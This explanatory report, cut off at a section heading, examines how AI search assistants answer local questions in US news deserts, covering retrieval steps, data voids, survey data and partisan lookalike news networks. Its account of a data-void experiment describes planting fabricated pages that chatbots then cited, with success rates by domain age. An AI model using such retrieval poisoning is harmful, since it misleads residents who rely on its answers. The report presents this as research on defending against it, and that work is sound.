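# AI search assistants in places without local journalism

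## How an assistant answers a local question, and why scarce sources should matter

A search-augmented assistant is a chatbot that looks up web pages and writes its answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches the web, Perplexity, and the AI features of Google Search. The companies offer these assistants for local matters as well as world affairs. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, for example, mentions restaurants, weather and local news. But answers to local questions depend heavily on what people nearby have published, and in a growing part of the United States they publish little.

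Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, who track American news outlets, call a county a news desert when it has no locally based source of news. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), a Local News Initiative article on the school's latest count, reports 238 news deserts, 26 of them new within the year. Closures in 2026 left five counties in southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch, with essentially no local journalism. The regional daily has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

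Medill's researchers check, where they can, that a newspaper covers local government meetings, such as those of school boards and county commissioners, and they exclude news aggregators, community message boards and "AI-generated content farms", according to the Local News Initiative's *Methodology*. A place can therefore be a news desert and still have many web pages about it. Some may come from pink-slime sites, which present themselves as independent local news while hiding partisan backing or mass production. Residents need an assistant working from such material to give accurate answers, be open about where they come from, and express doubt where the evidence is thin.

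### From the question to the answer

Suppose a resident of such a county asks, on the morning after a meeting, "What did the county board decide about the landfill?"

The system first determines whether to search. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that a model with the search tool may or may not use it, depending on the prompt. A model that answers from its training alone has no record of last night's vote, so any specific answer about it would be a guess.

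If the model does search, it rarely sends the resident's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific ones. Google's similar technique, "query fan-out", issues several related searches at once. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The landfill question does not name the county, so the assistant also needs to know where the resident is. ChatGPT can estimate a general location from the resident's internet address and add it to the query, but OpenAI warns that a network's location may make the estimate wrong and advises people to type in their town or postal code. If the assistant gets the location wrong, it could use excellent sources and summarize them accurately, but still describe what a different county's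 board did.

The wording of the rewritten query also affects which pages match. The county clerk's minutes may record a vote on a "solid waste facility application" while a partisan site uses "landfill" in its headline. Google says its systems can connect a search to pages that use different words, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. A false premise in the question is harder to correct. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that accuracy on news questions fell from between 88 and 96% to as low as 19% when the questions had the kinds of flaws real users introduce, including false premises. For example, if the board postponed its vote on the landfill, a resident who has heard a rumour might well ask why the board approved it.

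The queries then go to a search index, a stored record of the pages that a company's crawlers have visited. The index may belong to another company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that may receive queries from business and university accounts. If a page is not in the index, the assistant cannot use it in the answer, however good the page is. OpenAI asks publishers who want to appear in ChatGPT's results to let its crawler visit their sites, so a county weekly that blocks the crawler may disappear from the results even if its reporter attended the event in question.

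Bad pages also enter through the search index, where a search company can first block them. Google's spam policy forbids publishing pages in bulk to manipulate its rankings or its AI answers. An experiment by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, shows how much indexing matters. They invented 56 topics on which the web held little or nothing, published one fabricated page on each, and collected 504 answers from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The pages turned up in 31% of the answers overall, but the 15 pages on new sites that crawlers had to find unaided turned up in none of the 135 answers collected for them. Pages on a domain more than six years old turned up in 78% of answers from Gemini, 52% from Sonar Pro and 38% from ChatGPT. A pink-slime site that has been online for years is more like the old domain than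 the new ones, so an index that left out the researchers' obscure pages would probably include it.

Ranking puts the matching pages in order. Google says its AI features use the same core ranking and quality systems as ordinary Search. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT weighs multiple factors meant to help people find relevant, reliable information. A ranking that favours established newspapers can exclude a dubious site when forty pages compete for ten places. But if only four pages match, all four get in regardless of rank, unless the system also sets a minimum standard and returns fewer pages when some don't meet it.

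The model then receives only part of what the search found. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can adjust how much text from the results reaches the model, and a standard cap limits how much the search tool returns during a run. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can also open a page and search within it. The passage a model receives may not include the site's masthead or "about" page, where a careful reader would look for an owner. Guerra and colleagues used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web search, to examine which page features were associated with retrieval by ChatGPT. Accurate technical vocabulary was associated with 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and statistics with 2.11 times. Clear provenance, such as a named author or a contact page, was associated with slightly lower odds (0.88 times). These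 are associations, and the questions were trivia-like and unrelated to county government, but there is no sign here that publishers benefit from disclosing who they are. A system could catch a bad source at this stage by checking its domain against a list of known networks. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 domains in a search or restrict the search to up to 100.

When the model writes its answer, it has to reconcile the passages it has. Models seem to have some built-in preference for respectable sources. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) conflicting information from made-up sources, and found that they favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. The writing stage is also the natural place for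 a warning, such as "only one site reports this, and no official record confirms it". Guerra and colleagues found such a hedge in 26.8% of the 149 answers in which assistants drew on the fabricated pages. ChatGPT hedged in 54% of these cases when the user's question expressed doubt and in 21% when it was neutral, as most residents' questions about a landfill will be.

Citation is the last step. Guerra and colleagues identify four possible outcomes for a page. An answer can *cite* it (the content appears with a link), *use* it (the content appears without a link), *list* it (a link appears without the content), or leave it *absent*. In their experiment, 144 of the 156 successes were citations, so readers could usually see an address. Developers can obtain the full list of pages that a model consulted, which according to OpenAI is often longer than the list of citations. But an address does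 not show who owns the site. In July 2024, chatbots treated the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as local news outlets and failed to recognise them as Russian propaganda fronts, according to *AI and Data Voids* (2025) by McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. A resident who clicked through to such a site would find something that looks like a newspaper.

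Guerra and colleagues argue that this makes an assistant riskier than a list of links. Someone who looks up an obscure topic in a list of search results can see an odd mix of sources, including blogs and fringe forums, and no familiar names. An assistant's fluent paragraph leaves out those signals unless the model describes them.

### Data voids

Search engines had this trouble before chatbots did. In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Bing and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society used the title term for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of their main examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly made up of pages that services such as AccuWeather, City-Data and Yellowpages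 generate automatically for every town in the country, with a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. They wrote that, with so little competition, anyone could get a new page onto the first screen by including the town's name and doing a little optimisation.

Nobody had tried to exploit the data void around Harrold-Oklaunion. Golebiewski and boyd describe voids that manipulators fill on purpose, as when activists rushed to link the gunman in the 2017 church shooting at Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, to the left-wing movement Antifa before reporters had established much about him. They also describe voids that reflect a society's biases and that no group is exploiting. In the later edition of their report, they call data voids a "security vulnerability", which emphasizes attackers, but for local news, voids that nobody exploits may be more common.

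News deserts are identified by county and data voids by search, so either can occur without the other. A county with no newspaper may still post full minutes of every board meeting, which would let an assistant answer the landfill question well. There can also be a void on the landfill in a county with a newspaper, if the paper's only reporter was at the school board that night. Steven Waldman, president of Rebuild Local News, a coalition that lobbies for support of local journalism, points to "ghost newspapers", which still publish but do little local reporting. *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem* (Waldman, 2025) argues that as local reporting shrinks, assistants will rely more on press releases, social media posts and aggregation sites. Waldman calls this condition "data poverty" and says that AI companies cannot fix it by changing their code. His argument is plausible, but he supports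 it partly with an answer he prompted from ChatGPT, and his organisation has an interest in the conclusion that AI companies should pay for local news.

Google has acknowledged that scarce sources can lead to bad answers. After its AI summaries produced some embarrassing ones in May 2024, *AI Overviews*, a company blog post, explained the response to "How many rocks should I eat?" as the result of a data void. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, and few serious pages discussed it.

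Golebiewski and boyd also argued that removing bad pages does not work for long, because new ones can surface as easily as the old ones did unless something good replaces what was removed.

### Four failures

People who worry about assistants and local news tend to use "misinformation" to describe several different problems. Suppose a local board voted 4–3 to postpone a landfill expansion, after residents complained about their well water and the operator promised thirty jobs.

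An answer can be false, such as one saying that the board approved the expansion, or it can be true but one-sided. "The board postponed the expansion, delaying a project that the operator says would bring thirty jobs" contains no error, but it leaves out the wells. An assistant that retrieves only one press release will tend to produce one-sided answers like this, and a line-by-line fact-check won't catch the omission.

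The third failure is an undisclosed source. The answer may be correct and complete but come from a site that the landfill operator pays for, which the assistant describes as "local news reports". The reader then has no reason to discount the next answer from the same site, which may be less accurate. Source disclosure means telling the reader who is behind a site when that bears on its reliability, which a link alone does not do.

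The fourth failure is unwarranted confidence. Suppose an assistant states flatly that the board postponed the vote, based on one unsigned post. The claim happens to be true, but the assistant would have sounded just as confident if the post had been wrong. Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Measuring calibration requires a large set of answers. An assistant with weak evidence can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that what it found does not settle the matter. Here, it might usefully say that the agenda lists the landfill but the county has not yet posted the minutes. Abstaining every time would avoid all four failures but would not help users. Researchers have measured how often models abstain when they lack enough evidence.

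Detecting each of these failures requires different evidence. To identify a false answer, a researcher needs to know what the board did. To identify a one-sided answer, the researcher needs a fuller record of the meeting, because the answer alone doesn't show what was left out. To check disclosure, the researcher needs to know who owns the cited sites. A study that scores only correctness can give an assistant full marks and miss the other three problems.

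### Two examples with invented numbers

Two small calculations show why scarce sources should matter. Both use invented numbers.

In the first, an assistant retrieves ten pages at random from all those that match the landfill question, or every page if fewer than ten match. Three of the matching pages come from lookalike sites and 40 are credible. The chance that all ten retrieved pages are credible is (33 × 32 × 31) / (43 × 42 × 41), or about 44%, so the assistant has a 56% chance of retrieving at least one lookalike. On average, though, lookalikes make up only 3 in 43 of the retrieved pages, or 7%, and the credible majority can contradict them. The credible pages then disappear while the three lookalikes stay.

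| Credible pages | Lookalike pages | Pages retrieved | Chance of at least one lookalike | Average share of lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 10 | 56% | 7% |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 84% | 13% |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 100% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 75% |

In the last row, the assistant retrieves all four pages, and three of them are lookalikes. The two percentage columns show how often an assistant retrieves at least one bad page and how much of its evidence comes from bad pages. Even where news is plentiful, an assistant will retrieve a bad page quite often, so a study that counts any such retrieval could find a problem nearly everywhere. The share of evidence from bad pages rises much more steeply as news becomes scarcer, and it is the better guide to what the answer will contain.

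Real systems rank pages instead of drawing them at random, which probably sharpens the contrast. In the first row, a decent ranking would do better than 7%, because it has forty credible pages to fill ten places. In the last row, it can move the one credible page to the top, which helps if the model gives more weight to what comes first, but it has no other credible pages to replace the remaining three.

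The second calculation shows how reports change confidence in a claim. Suppose that before any search, the claim "the board approved the expansion" is as likely to be true as false, so its odds are 1 to 1. A report doubles the odds if its publisher is twice as likely to run it when the claim is true as when it is false. Three such reports, if independent, raise the odds to 2, then 4, then 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

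If one hidden owner wrote the story once and posted it under three mastheads, the second and third reports add no evidence to the first. The odds are then 2 to 1, which justifies 67% confidence. An assistant that treats the three reports as independent will state 89% confidence. Over many such questions, it will be wrong one time in three, while its stated confidence implies one in nine. If the owner would have run the story whether or not it was true, even the first report adds no evidence, and confidence should stay at the initial 50%.

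Hidden common ownership also occurs in practice. Sadeghi describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that publish no original reporting and repeat claims from Russian state media and allied sources. The effect of repetition in Schuster's experiment is what one would expect if models counted reports without checking whether they share an origin.

The two calculations compound each other in the county with one credible page. Suppose that page denies that the board approved the expansion, the three lookalikes say it did, and each report shifts the odds by a factor of two in its own direction. If an assistant treats all four pages as independent, the odds are 8 to 2 in favour of the claim, or 80%. If it recognises that the three lookalikes have one owner and counts them as one source, the odds are even, and the assistant should tell the resident that the accounts conflict and suggest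 asking the county clerk.

### What the theory predicts

In the first example, a political group might have built the three lookalike sites years earlier, before any chatbot could search the web, to reach voters on social media. As the newspapers closed, the lookalikes' share of the evidence rose from 7% to 75%, though none of their pages changed. The theory therefore predicts that scarcity alone makes an assistant depend more on bad sources, even if nobody has targeted the assistant. Deliberately planted sources should also do more harm in these places, for the same reason.

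The prediction could be wrong for three reasons. Mass-produced sites may never have mentioned the landfill, in which case the search returns almost nothing and the assistant has to decide whether to decline to answer, rather than which sources to trust. Lookalike sites may also cluster where there are votes or advertising money to win, and ignore the emptiest counties. And one credible page can be enough if it is the board's own minutes and the model gives them the weight that Schuster's results suggest it might.

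The theory predicts that assistants do well where coverage is dense and worse where it is sparse, and evidence from general news fits the first part. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that many chatbots with web search answered factual questions about same-day news with 94–96% accuracy. Sadeghi found the leading chatbots reliable on heavily reported events. When asked about the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine, all but one of those tested correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The study of same-day news also found markedly lower accuracy for questions in Hindi, which it attributes to the retrieval systems and not to the models, so the pages a system can reach seem to matter a good deal.

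The other half needs a comparison, ideally of answers to the same question about many counties with different amounts of reporting. Guerra and colleagues show that one page can be enough when nothing competes with it, but all 56 of their topics were data voids, and they say they cannot yet compare their success rate with one for well-covered subjects. They also cite an audit in which Alyukov and colleagues compared data voids and deliberate seeding as explanations for Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers, and favoured data voids. That audit concerned international propaganda, whereas a county landfill has a far smaller audience and far fewer people with a reason to lie about it.

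## Maps and surveys: where local reporting has gone and where residents turn

The theory predicts worse answers where reporting is scarce, so testing it requires a measure of scarcity. Researchers usually start with Medill's annual count of news outlets.

### How Medill classifies a county

Medill's researchers sort the country's 3,144 counties into those with no local news outlet, those with one, and those with two or more. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) reports that their database held about 8,000 outlets that year, more than two-thirds of them newspapers. The rest were digital-only sites, ethnic and foreign-language media, and public broadcasters that produce local news. The researchers added commercial television stations in 2026 (Medill Local News Initiative, *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report*, 2026). If a television station can now keep a county from being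 counted as a news desert, this change can only have lowered the number of deserts, so it does not explain the latest rise.

The database includes only outlets that do some reporting of their own. For newspapers, the researchers start from press association lists and trade databases, then read several editions where they can. For independent websites, they look for coverage of eight topics that the Federal Communications Commission calls critical information needs, and drop any site that has published nothing for six months.

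Patch has more than 11,000 local sites, too many to read by hand, so the Local News Initiative wrote a program that pulled the ten latest stories from each. It counted a site as active if at least two of those stories were original reporting from the past month. Only 535 Patch sites, about one in twenty, were included in the 2025 database. Almost all of the network's sites were newsletters of aggregated items, which Medill's map excludes but a search engine can still find.

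This threshold is low, since a Patch site counts if it publishes two original stories in a month, and a county with even one outlet is not a news desert. The map is stricter about location, because an outlet counts only where it is based, however far it reaches. Metzger reports that public broadcasters' signals reach 82% of news deserts. Some of those stations may now cut back, because Congress withdrew more than $1 billion in federal funding for public broadcasting in July 2025.

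### The 2026 count

The 2026 report counts 238 deserts, 26 more than a year earlier and the largest one-year rise in records that go back at least five years. That puts the 2025 count at 212, although many accounts of the 2025 report give 213. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025), written when the report came out, gives 213 counties with no outlet and 1,524 with one, while the report's PDF edition gives 212 and 1,525. Both pairs add up to 1,737, so Medill appears to have moved one county from "none" to "one" after publication. The web introduction to the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) still gives 213.

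Medill had revised its figures before. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reported 208 news deserts for 2024, and Medill's 2025 report puts that year's number at 206. A correction of one or two counties hardly matters beside a rise of 26, but it matters more for the year before, when the whole increase was six.

The Local News Initiative describes 2026 as the year a stream of newspaper closures became "a raging river". Its figures suggest that the growth in news deserts depended at least as much on where papers closed as on how many did. The country lost 170 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026, or nearly three a week, compared with 148 in a year in the previous report. That is an increase of about 15%, or less if the earlier figure covers a shorter period, yet the annual rise in news deserts more than quadrupled.

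This is probably because so many counties had only one outlet left, typically a weekly. A rural county becomes a news desert as soon as its only weekly closes, while a closure in a suburb with three other papers doesn't change the map. Illinois lost 30 papers, the most of any state and twice as many as Iowa, which had the second most losses. Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen of them in June alone. Five southern Illinois counties, from Alexander in the west to Edwards in the east, were left with almost no local journalism. Small owners there and elsewhere had thin margins, and the price of newsprint had risen by nearly 18% in a year.

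Medill's best-known figure is that 50 million Americans have "limited or no access" to local news. That is the total population of the 1,737 counties that had one outlet or none in 2025, so it includes even people whose county has a good weekly. Five million of the 50 million live in Georgia.

News deserts tend to be poor and rural. In 2025, median household income in desert counties was $61,595, compared with $77,719 nationally, and 20.5% of adults had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36.2%. On average, fewer than half of residents could get the fastest broadband. New outlets mostly open elsewhere. Medill counted 75 startups in the past year, but more than 90% of digital-only local sites are in metropolitan counties. In 2025, Metzger's team estimated that 249 counties had a better than 40% chance of becoming deserts within ten years.

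### Outlets, journalists and stories

Counting news deserts by county works badly where counties do little governing. Massachusetts has none on Medill's map. But as What Works points out, it has 351 cities and towns, each with its own council or select board and school committee, and a town with a strong local outlet can sit next to one with none. Nearly half of Americans reported this kind of gap in a Pew Research Center survey (2019), saying that their local news media mostly covered an area other than the one they lived in.

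One alternative is to count journalists. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) presents the coalition's annual study with Muck Rack, which sells media databases and software to public relations teams. The study estimates the number of "local journalist equivalents" from how often people publish, for what kind of outlet and about which area, and adjusts for those who work part-time or write for several outlets. The national average is 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from roughly 40 in 2002. Last year's figure was 8.2, but the method has changed since, so the small drop may not reflect a real decline.

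About 70% of counties, with 209 million people, fall below the average of 7.8 journalists per 100,000 people. That is four times Medill's 50 million, largely because the standard is different. A few well-staffed places pull the average up, so a county with a decent newsroom can still fall below it. The average itself is more informative, since at that rate a county of 26,000 people has two journalists.

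Suppose those two work for the only weekly in a county with a board of commissioners, five town councils and three school districts. The paper covers the commissioners and the largest district, prints the football results, and covers the other two districts only when there is a dispute. It would pass Medill's check because its recent editions report on local government meetings. But a parent in one of the smaller districts could still go a year without reading anything about the board that sets the school budget.

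Muck Rack's data suggest that such gaps are common. The company's analysts took 4.2 million articles published between January and March 2026 and kept the 181,949 that they could tie to a specific place. They found no article about education that named a local community in 77% of counties. The figures were similar for health (76%), the environment (77%) and transportation (82%). News deserts make up less than 8% of counties. So even if every desert is among the 77%, about 69% of all counties have an outlet by Medill's count but had no education story in the sample.

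It seems unlikely that so many newspapers ignored their schools for three months, particularly since Medill tries to confirm that the papers it lists cover public meetings. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, which filtered out about 96% of the articles. Many of those must have been national news, but the filter may also have dropped county weeklies' stories that mention "the board" without naming the town. A paper that publishes little online would also have contributed few articles. The 77% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of counties with no education reporting. It may be a better measure of how much of that reporting a program can find and match to a place, as an assistant also has to do. Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack offer the full dataset to researchers, who could compare it with the back issues of a sample of weeklies.

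In counties with fewer than five journalist equivalents per 100,000 residents, nearly one local article in five is about crime and justice, a share roughly 50% higher than in counties with more journalists. An assistant that accurately summarised the coverage of such a county could still make the place sound more dangerous than it is.

Another approach is to map the stories themselves. *Towards Identifying Local Content Deserts with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Aubin Le Quéré, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a content desert as an area that the local press systematically undercovers or does not cover. Earlier researchers mostly did this mapping by hand. In the largest such effort, Napoli and Weber examined 100 communities and found that those with a higher proportion of Hispanic or Latino residents tended to have less robust journalism. In Switzerland, Vogler and colleagues used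 software to pick out place names in local news and found that the number of different places mentioned seemed to be falling.

Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues tested whether small, cheap language models could identify which places news articles cover. They had 127 people label 150 articles, with each person reading the headline and first 250 words of five, and compared the answers with those of three models. The model they chose, Llama 3 8B, did fairly well at listing places. Of the places it named, 74% matched one that at least two people had named, and it missed 19% of the places that people had listed. But it identified an article's main location correctly only 58% of the time, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because a story can mention a town without being about it. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

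The researchers then ran the model on 1,000 articles from two New York outlets, the nonprofit site The City and the New York Post. The City named individual boroughs more often than the Post did, but it gave proportionally more attention to Manhattan and Brooklyn than to Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island. When the Post did name a borough, the story was more likely to be about crime. So coverage can be uneven even in a city with many journalists. This demonstration covered only two outlets, though. A national map of content deserts would need the text of thousands of small papers, many of which may be hard to collect.

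### Where residents turn

People in news deserts do not seem to feel they are missing much. For a survey that Medill published in early 2026, the polling firm Qualtrics questioned 500 residents of desert counties and 500 of counties with plenty of local news. According to Briefly's *Many people who live in "local news deserts" don't feel deprived*, the two groups follow the news at nearly the same rate, and those in deserts appear satisfied with social media, television and other substitutes.

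Among news desert residents who follow the news daily, 51% said they got local news from non-journalistic sources such as social media groups, influencers, and friends and family. Medill, quoted in beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, interprets this as slightly more people relying on such sources than on news organisations. The sample is too small to support that. With 500 respondents, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and it is wider for the subgroup that follows the news daily, so the survey supports only an estimate of about half.

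Among individual sources, social media groups (42%) and local television (41%) ranked highest, followed by search engines (35%), friends and family (33%) and influencers (30%). Local radio and podcasts were at 25%, and digital-only local news sites at 23%, according to MediaPost's *Starved For News*. Residents of news deserts also have less contact with journalism. Media Confidential's *News Deserts Turning To Alternatives For Local News* (2026) reports that 9% had ever spoken with a local journalist, against 22% in the comparison counties, and that 15% subscribed or donated to a local outlet, against 33%. People who have never dealt with a local reporter may find it harder to notice when an AI assistant's answer has no reporting behind it, though the survey did not test this.

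Few Americans say they get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in an August 2025 survey of 5,153 people, 2% of adults did so often, 7% sometimes and 75% never. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. In December 2025, Pew asked the narrower question of where people turn first for more information about a breaking story, and it published the results in 2026. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* gives them as 36% for a preferred news organisation, 28% for search engines, 19% for social media and 1% for AI chatbots.

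These figures probably understate how many people read AI-written answers about the news. Google puts AI summaries in its search results, so people who told Pew they use search engines may well have read one. That matters in news deserts, where a third of daily news followers use search engines for local news. The surveys are also getting old. By June 2026, 44% of Americans had used ChatGPT for some purpose, double the share in 2023, according to a Pew study covered in Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's national samples do not show whether people in news deserts use chatbots more or less than anyone else. Deserts have older populations and worse broadband, which would suggest less use, but they also have fewer alternatives, which would suggest more.

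OpenAI reported in *A Different Path on Local News*, a newsletter post from early 2026, that ChatGPT receives about one million local-news prompts a week. Most were about community events and local businesses; crime and emergency response; or legislation, courts and public policy. The share about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled after January 17, as a large winter storm arrived.

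ChatGPT was already handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to Ground News' *ChatGPT Now Handles 2.5 Billion Prompts a Day*, so a million a week about local news is roughly one prompt in 17,500. The number of people affected may still be considerable. If all the local news prompts came from the United States, and people in counties with one outlet or none asked as often as everyone else, those counties would send about 140,000 a week. OpenAI gives no breakdown by place. It also does not explain how it decided what counts as local news, so the total may or may not include questions such as when the county dump opens.

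In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would expand its funding of Axios Local, a chain of newsletters due to reach 43 communities in 2026, so the company had a reason to present demand as strong. It acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that ChatGPT can find local news only if reporters are still producing it.

*The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) found that Chicago-area residents remained keen on local news but distrusted news made with AI. Despite this interest, traffic to local papers' websites has fallen by 50%, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The decline was under way before chatbots could search the web. Metzger had already reported a drop of more than 40% at 100 of the largest papers over the four years to 2025.

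### What a search engine can find

None of these maps shows what a search engine can find about a place. Medill counts news organisations rather than the web pages an assistant needs. A weekly may cover its county thoroughly but publish only in print, behind a paywall, or on a site that blocks crawlers. Medill would count that county as having a news source, even though an assistant might find nothing.

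A news desert can still get some coverage. A television station two counties away may send a crew when a factory closes. Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, publishes stories about the southern end of the state and shares them with other outlets. In October 2026 it gained an affiliate, Southern Illinois Source, which has a $100,000 grant and plans to use students and freelancers to report on the region's news deserts. A closed newspaper's archive may also stay online for years, and an assistant that relies on it could give the previous sheriff's name when asked about the current one.

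A direct measurement would send a search engine the same questions about many counties and examine the results. The closest study so far, *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* by Greene, Pisharody and Shapiro, instead compared the browsing of millions of Microsoft Edge users inside and outside news deserts. It found little evidence that people in deserts visited more low-quality sites, or that search engines and social media were more likely to send them to such sites. People in deserts did seem to read more national news.

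This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that junk replaces a newspaper when it closes. If residents mostly respond by reading about national politics, they will seldom run into a bad page about the county board. But Greene and colleagues measured all browsing, and local questions are probably a small part of that, so search results about school boards could get much worse without changing an average across millions of people.

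## Investigations of partisan and automated sites that pose as local news

Medill's database excludes sites that only pose as local news. Most of the evidence about them comes from reporters and researchers who have traced individual networks to their owners.

### Two new publications in Alaska

In the summer of 2026, two new publications, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, were covering Alaska's US Senate race between the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and his Democratic challenger, Mary Peltola. In an August 7 report, the Juneau Independent, a nonprofit online newspaper in the state capital, traced the first to American Independent Media, a progressive publisher, and the second to One Nation, a nonprofit allied with Senate Republicans, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The Alaska Independent had registered its web address on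 May 30, about five months before the election. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had no connection to The Alaska Independent.

Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, used Meta's advertising disclosures to link One Nation to the Navigator, a site that called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier". The disclosures showed that One Nation had bought advertisements promoting the Navigator's articles. They also led Legum to five more One Nation sites, in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and New Hampshire. The Navigator disclosed its ownership only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site.

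The Navigator's web address was registered on March 20, 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. The site's source code showed that somebody had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. The earlier date made the site look older than it was.

One unsigned Navigator story said Sullivan was "leading efforts" against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was his vote for a 2025 law that 84 senators supported. Sullivan was not the bill's sponsor, and he became a co-sponsor about a week before it passed. An assistant that summarised the story as "Sullivan voted for the fentanyl law" would be correct but would still give a voter an inflated idea of his role.

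The Georgia site, Peach State Post, reprinted the full text of a story by 11Alive, an Atlanta news outlet, with a "Read more here" link at the end. Such copying gives a campaign site accurate local news that an assistant might retrieve to answer an ordinary question. It also means an assistant can find two copies of the same report.

The Juneau Independent, which did the tracing in Alaska, is itself financially fragile. Reporters from the Juneau Empire launched it in June 2025. The Independent, now a competitor, reports that the Empire has since closed an office where eight people worked a few years ago, and mostly publishes rewritten press releases under generic "staff" bylines. In June 2026, the Independent told readers that it would run out of money unless something changed. A month later, after hundreds of people had donated, it still could not cover its costs. A county with no newsroom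 has nobody nearby to do this kind of checking, so an assistant searching for news there may find a lookalike site and no article that exposes it.

### Methods for harder cases

Much of the evidence of One Nation's involvement was public. Owners are harder to identify when they buy no political advertising and register their web addresses through a privacy service. In those cases, investigators look for traces that several sites share.

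Many websites use an outside service to count their visitors, and the code of each page contains the number of the account that receives the counts. If a supposed weekly in Ohio and another in Arizona carry the same number, the same people probably run both. The numbers can also match because somebody copied one site's code, including the account number. A shared server is weaker evidence, because a hosting company may put thousands of unrelated customers on one machine. It is stronger evidence if the server holds only forty sites and they all look like newspapers. Identical layouts mean little, since anyone can buy a design, but "about us" pages that differ only in the town's name are hard to explain by chance.

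These clues are not fully independent, because a contractor who builds websites for many clients could give them all the same template, server and analytics account, even if the clients don't know of one another. Technical traces therefore identify who operates a group of sites, but finding who pays for them usually takes documents. State business registers may name a company's officers. Nonprofits' tax returns list grants and large contractors, and political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections, report whom they paid. These documents don't always reveal the original donors. One Nation's tax status lets it keep its donors secret, so Legum could establish who ran the six sites but not whose money paid for them.

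### Metric Media

The most extensive work of this kind concerns Metric Media, a conservative network. The Lansing State Journal, a Michigan newspaper, drew attention to it in October 2019. Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism then used shared traces to map its extent. In *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories*, Bengani (2019) identified at least 450 local and business news sites. Metric Media had set up at least 189 of them within the previous year, as local news networks in ten states. Five corporate entities ran all 450 sites under the branding of 21 networks.

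Each site distributed thousands of software-generated articles and a smaller number of reported stories. Even at 2,000 articles a site, the total would be 900,000. Few county weeklies could publish that much, and the volume gives search engines many pages with town names on them.

Bengani traced many of the sites to the businessman Brian Timpone. His earlier company, Journatic, had supplied newspapers with cheap local copy until journalists revealed in 2012 that it had plagiarised and used fake bylines. It then changed its name. The network had more than a thousand sites by August 2020, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating local partisan shadow news*, and more than 1,200 according to its *Tow Center audience study* (2022). Metric Media's stated purpose was to fill the "growing void" left by years of cuts at established newspapers.

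A New York Times investigation, quoted in What Works' *Fake news* (2021), described the operation as "rooted in deception". Its funding took longer to trace than its websites. Kennedy's *Priyanjana Bengani talks about 'pink slime' and her research on disinformation* described right-wing interests paying through a chain of interlocking organisations for propaganda in the form of local news. Kennedy noted that stale content made a site such as the North Boston News seem harmless, and predicted that the network would become active again for the 2022 midterms. In October 2022, the Tow Center reported that PACs and nonprofits were using the network to provide campaign services to conservative candidates. Columbia Journalism Review's *'Pink slime' network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) identified oil-and-gas and shipping magnates among the PACs' backers.

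A site's domain ages even when the site publishes little or nothing. The first Metric Media sites are now more than six years old, like the domain that did best in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

Most of the network's articles may still be accurate. The Center for Health Journalism's *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’* lists basketball scores, church schedules and recaps of school board meetings as the usual contents of pink-slime sites. An assistant could get a correct score or meeting date from such a page. The school board recaps also weaken the objection that mass-produced sites might never mention local government, although a recap that software compiled from an agenda would probably miss the argument about the wells.

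### Left-leaning networks and the dispute over the label

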